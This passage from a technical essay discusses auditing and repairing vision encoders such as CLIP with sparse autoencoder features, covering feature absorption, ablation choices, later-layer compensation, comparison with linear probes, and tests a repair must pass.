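None of the 9,600 pairs with a dictionary of random directions passed, so the matches are far better than chance. But most single-feature edits did not carry over for SigLIP, the closest of these models to CLIP.

Similar directions are not enough, because two features can point the same way but respond to different patches. At the edited layer, the error is

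$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the two directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between their activations across all patches, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall activity. With $r = 1$ and both cosines at 0.9, the error is 0.38, and the pair would fail a limit of 0.25 at that layer.

Li tested single features, but the CLIP repairs often switch off a whole set. A set may be more reproducible than the individual features in it, because a second dictionary could divide the same information differently. An auditor can check this by training a second dictionary, repeating the whole selection procedure and comparing the two repaired encoders.

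### Split and absorbed features

In feature splitting, a broad feature is replaced by several narrower ones, which often happens when the dictionary is larger. In feature absorption, a general feature doesn't activate on some examples it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) gives the example of a feature for Asia that doesn't activate on India, because the feature for India already includes "Asia".

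The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Let $t$ and $h$ be perpendicular unit vectors for text in general and for handwriting. A patch with handwriting has the activation $t + h$. Rebuilding it with two separate features takes activations of 1 and 1, a total of 2, while one merged feature pointing along $t + h$ takes an activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The penalty therefore favours the merged feature, and the general text feature stays off.

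The table below uses invented numbers to show how this affects a repair. In each picture, a written word adds 0.10 to the wrong class's score.

| Picture | From general text feature | From handwriting feature | From neon-sign feature | Left after switching off the general feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed label | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Handwritten note | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Neon sign | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

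The repair removes only 40% of the effect across the three pictures, but an auditor who tested only printed labels would conclude that it had worked completely.

Vision dictionaries show similar fragmentation. On CLIP's ViT-B/16, Choi and colleagues found that a single "beer bottle" feature in a standard SAE corresponded to five features in their own dictionary. The five features responded to narrower patterns such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs on DINOv2 often use different features for neighbouring patches of the same object, which leaves holes in each feature's activation map.

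They trace the problem to the training objective, which scores each patch separately. Shuffling the patches of a picture wouldn't change the score, so training doesn't favour a single feature that covers a whole object. Their alternative encourages neighbouring patches to share features. Its features matched whole concepts better, but it reconstructed fine spatial detail less well, which could be a drawback when auditing for small watermarks or short words that cover only a patch or two.

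*A is for Absorption* (2024) reports that absorption in language models is more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. A smaller dictionary may reduce absorption, but it may also combine unrelated things in one feature. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) describes a dictionary for CLIP that grouped swimming pools and billiards tables under the concept "pool", probably because captions use the same word for both.

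Auditors can look for feature absorption with a test from language-model research. They train a linear probe to detect text, then collect the pictures where the probe correctly detects it but the main text feature is inactive. If another feature is active on these pictures and points in a similar direction to the probe, it has probably absorbed part of the text cue and should be included in the edit.

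### Features that fire without driving the output

A complete list of features that respond to a cue may still include many that have no effect on the prediction. In small models trained on formal languages, *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) found that most SAE features had no causal effect on the computation. Firing rate is also a poor guide to causal importance. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) compared 20 SAEs and found a rank correlation of only 0.24 between the two. In three of the four SAE designs, features that fired rarely were more likely to matter.

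The evidence from vision models is weaker. Removing any feature that Li sampled changed the encoder's output, but a change counted if it was at least one ten-thousandth of the output's size. A change that small would rarely alter a prediction.

The patch where a feature is most active may not contain the cue that triggered it. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) describes a "Despair" feature that was most active on a patch of floor but was triggered by spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. Attention had carried information about the pills to the floor patch. An auditor who covered only the most active patch would leave the cue in the picture.

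### Choosing an ablation value

To test whether a feature drives the output, an auditor replaces its activation with zero or with the feature's mean or median activation. The choice can change how features rank. In this invented example, each unit of activation adds 0.01 to a class score, and the picture has a watermark.

| Feature | Mean | Median | Activation with watermark | Change, set to zero | Change, set to mean | Change, set to median |
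|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires at 2.0 on 30% of pictures | 0.6 | 0 | 2.0 | −0.020 | −0.014 | −0.020 |
| Always active near 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.4 | −0.054 | −0.004 | −0.004 |

Most of the second feature's effect under zero ablation comes from removing activity that is present in every picture, and only 0.004 comes from the watermark. As a result, zero ablation makes the second feature look almost three times as important as the first. Separating the two effects matters for CLIP because hundreds of features can be active on each token.

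Permanently setting a feature to any fixed value stops it from distinguishing one picture from another. The choice of value still affects the result because it determines the constant added to every picture's representation. Setting the watermark feature to its mean of 0.6 adds a trace of it to clean pictures, while setting an always-active feature to zero can move it far outside its normal range. Auditors should report results for at least two values. If only zero ablation works, the edit may have disrupted the encoder without specifically removing the cue.

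Random features are a useful control for such disruption. In one test of gender skew in CLIP, they did about as well as the gender features. For a fair comparison, the control features also have to be active, because switching off features that hardly ever fire would do nothing and make almost any targeted edit look good. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, uses 20 randomly chosen active features as a baseline for its language-model classifiers.

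### Compensation in later layers

Later layers can restore part of what an edit removes, as Gandelsman and colleagues found when they ablated neurons. An auditor can measure this by comparing the edit's total effect with its direct effect, which is the effect when the outputs of later attention and MLP blocks are fixed at their original values.

Suppose removing a watermark feature directly lowers the "carton" score by 0.030, but the total effect is a drop of only 0.012. Later blocks have then restored 0.018, perhaps by using information about the watermark from other patches. The auditor could extend the edit to those patches or move it to a later layer, although the watermark may be harder to separate from the object in that layer.

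Later layers can also magnify small differences. In one of Li's pairs, the two edits were similar at the layer where Li made them (an error of 0.18) but clearly different at the output (0.45), and this persisted on new images. Checks at the edited layer take little compute and predicted the outcome correctly for about 99% of pairs, so they are useful for screening, but the final test has to use the encoder's output.

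### Probes, mean differences and fine-tuning

When the auditor already knows the cue, there are simpler ways to find its direction. One is a linear probe. Another is the mean difference, which needs no training:

$$v = \bar{x}_{\text{cue}} - \bar{x}_{\text{no cue}}, \qquad x' = x - \frac{\langle x, v\rangle}{\|v\|^2}\,v$$

The first equation gives the direction, and the second removes it from an activation $x$.

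In language models, sparse features have not been better than simpler tools for detecting known concepts. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compared a procedure that chose among several kinds of ordinary probe with one that could also choose probes built on SAE features. With plenty of balanced data, adding the SAE probes slightly reduced performance. This makes sense because an ordinary probe can use the whole activation, while an SAE probe uses only a few features.

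Comparisons also depend on how strong the ordinary probe is. According to the survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), the apparent advantage of SAE features in work by Kantamneni and colleagues shrank when ordinary probes could also combine information from all tokens. A test on CLIP should likewise give the SAE features and the ordinary probe the same patches.

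Results from vision models suggest that a single feature is often an incomplete detector. Choi and colleagues tried to recognise the classes of six image datasets using features from a standard SAE on ViT-B/16. The area under the precision-recall curve (1 is perfect) was 0.48 with the best feature for each class and 0.55 with the best five. Fel and colleagues compared the directions that a supervised vision transformer uses for its classes with the closest features in top-$k$ SAEs. The average similarity was only 0.29, even with 32,000 features.

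The best tool probably depends on how much the cue varies between images. A red tint looks much the same in every picture, and a mean difference was enough to repair the melanoma classifier. Written words vary more, and in CLIP's attention heads the average text direction located them poorly, while individual sparse features did much better. Fine-tuning can also handle varied cues, but it needs suitable training images and changes many weights at once, so its side effects are harder to predict.

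Defenders of SAEs often reply that SAEs are mainly useful for discovering unknown cues, not for removing known ones. This seems right for most audits. An auditor can't train a probe for a cue they haven't thought of, but a dictionary may reveal that graffiti or a red background affects a class. Instability also matters less for discovery, because a feature that appears in only one run can still point to a real shortcut, which the auditor can confirm by editing pictures. However, one run will miss some cues, so it is worth searching several dictionaries. Once a cue is known, a sparse-feature repair should be tested against a mean difference and fine-tuning.

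### Conditions for a fix that holds up

A repair is convincing only if it reduces the error more than ablating comparable random features does. For CLIP's ViT-B/32, an auditor could ablate 20 random sets that match the targeted set in number of features and roughly match it in average activity and total size. If the targeted set were no better than a random one, it would reduce the error more than all 20 only about 5% of the time. Repeating the test with a mean-difference direction would show whether the dictionary was needed.

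The test data must be new in every respect that influenced the choice of features. Tests of typographic attacks need both new photographs and new words, because many text features respond to particular words. The auditor should also choose the layer, thresholds and ablation value before looking at the test results. With 1,000 photographs and an accuracy near 70%, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so a one-point difference between two separate test sets could easily be due to chance.

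The auditor should also test the repair on forms of the cue that weren't used to build it. Features chosen with printed words could be tested on handwriting, neon signs and engraved plates, and features chosen with one agency's watermark could be tested on another's. For backgrounds, features chosen with photographs of lakes could be tested on rivers and harbours. A repair that fails this test may still be useful, but only against the form of the cue used to build it.

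To find side effects, the auditor should test tasks that need the removed information. For a text edit, these include reading words and recognising menus, book covers and shop signs. For a demographic edit, they include searches that name a group. Counting how many individual predictions change also helps. Testing the other known cues would show whether the encoder now relies on them more.

Finally, someone who knows the fix should try to defeat it. For a typographic defence, the attacker could look for words that still raise the wrong class's score while the disabled features are inactive, then vary the font, size and position. The auditor should allow the same number of attempts against the original and edited encoders. Average success rates can be misleading because an attacker can try many words on the same picture. If each word makes the edited encoder misclassify 2% of pictures, independently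 of the others, an attacker who tries 100 words on a picture has about an 87% chance of finding one that works.
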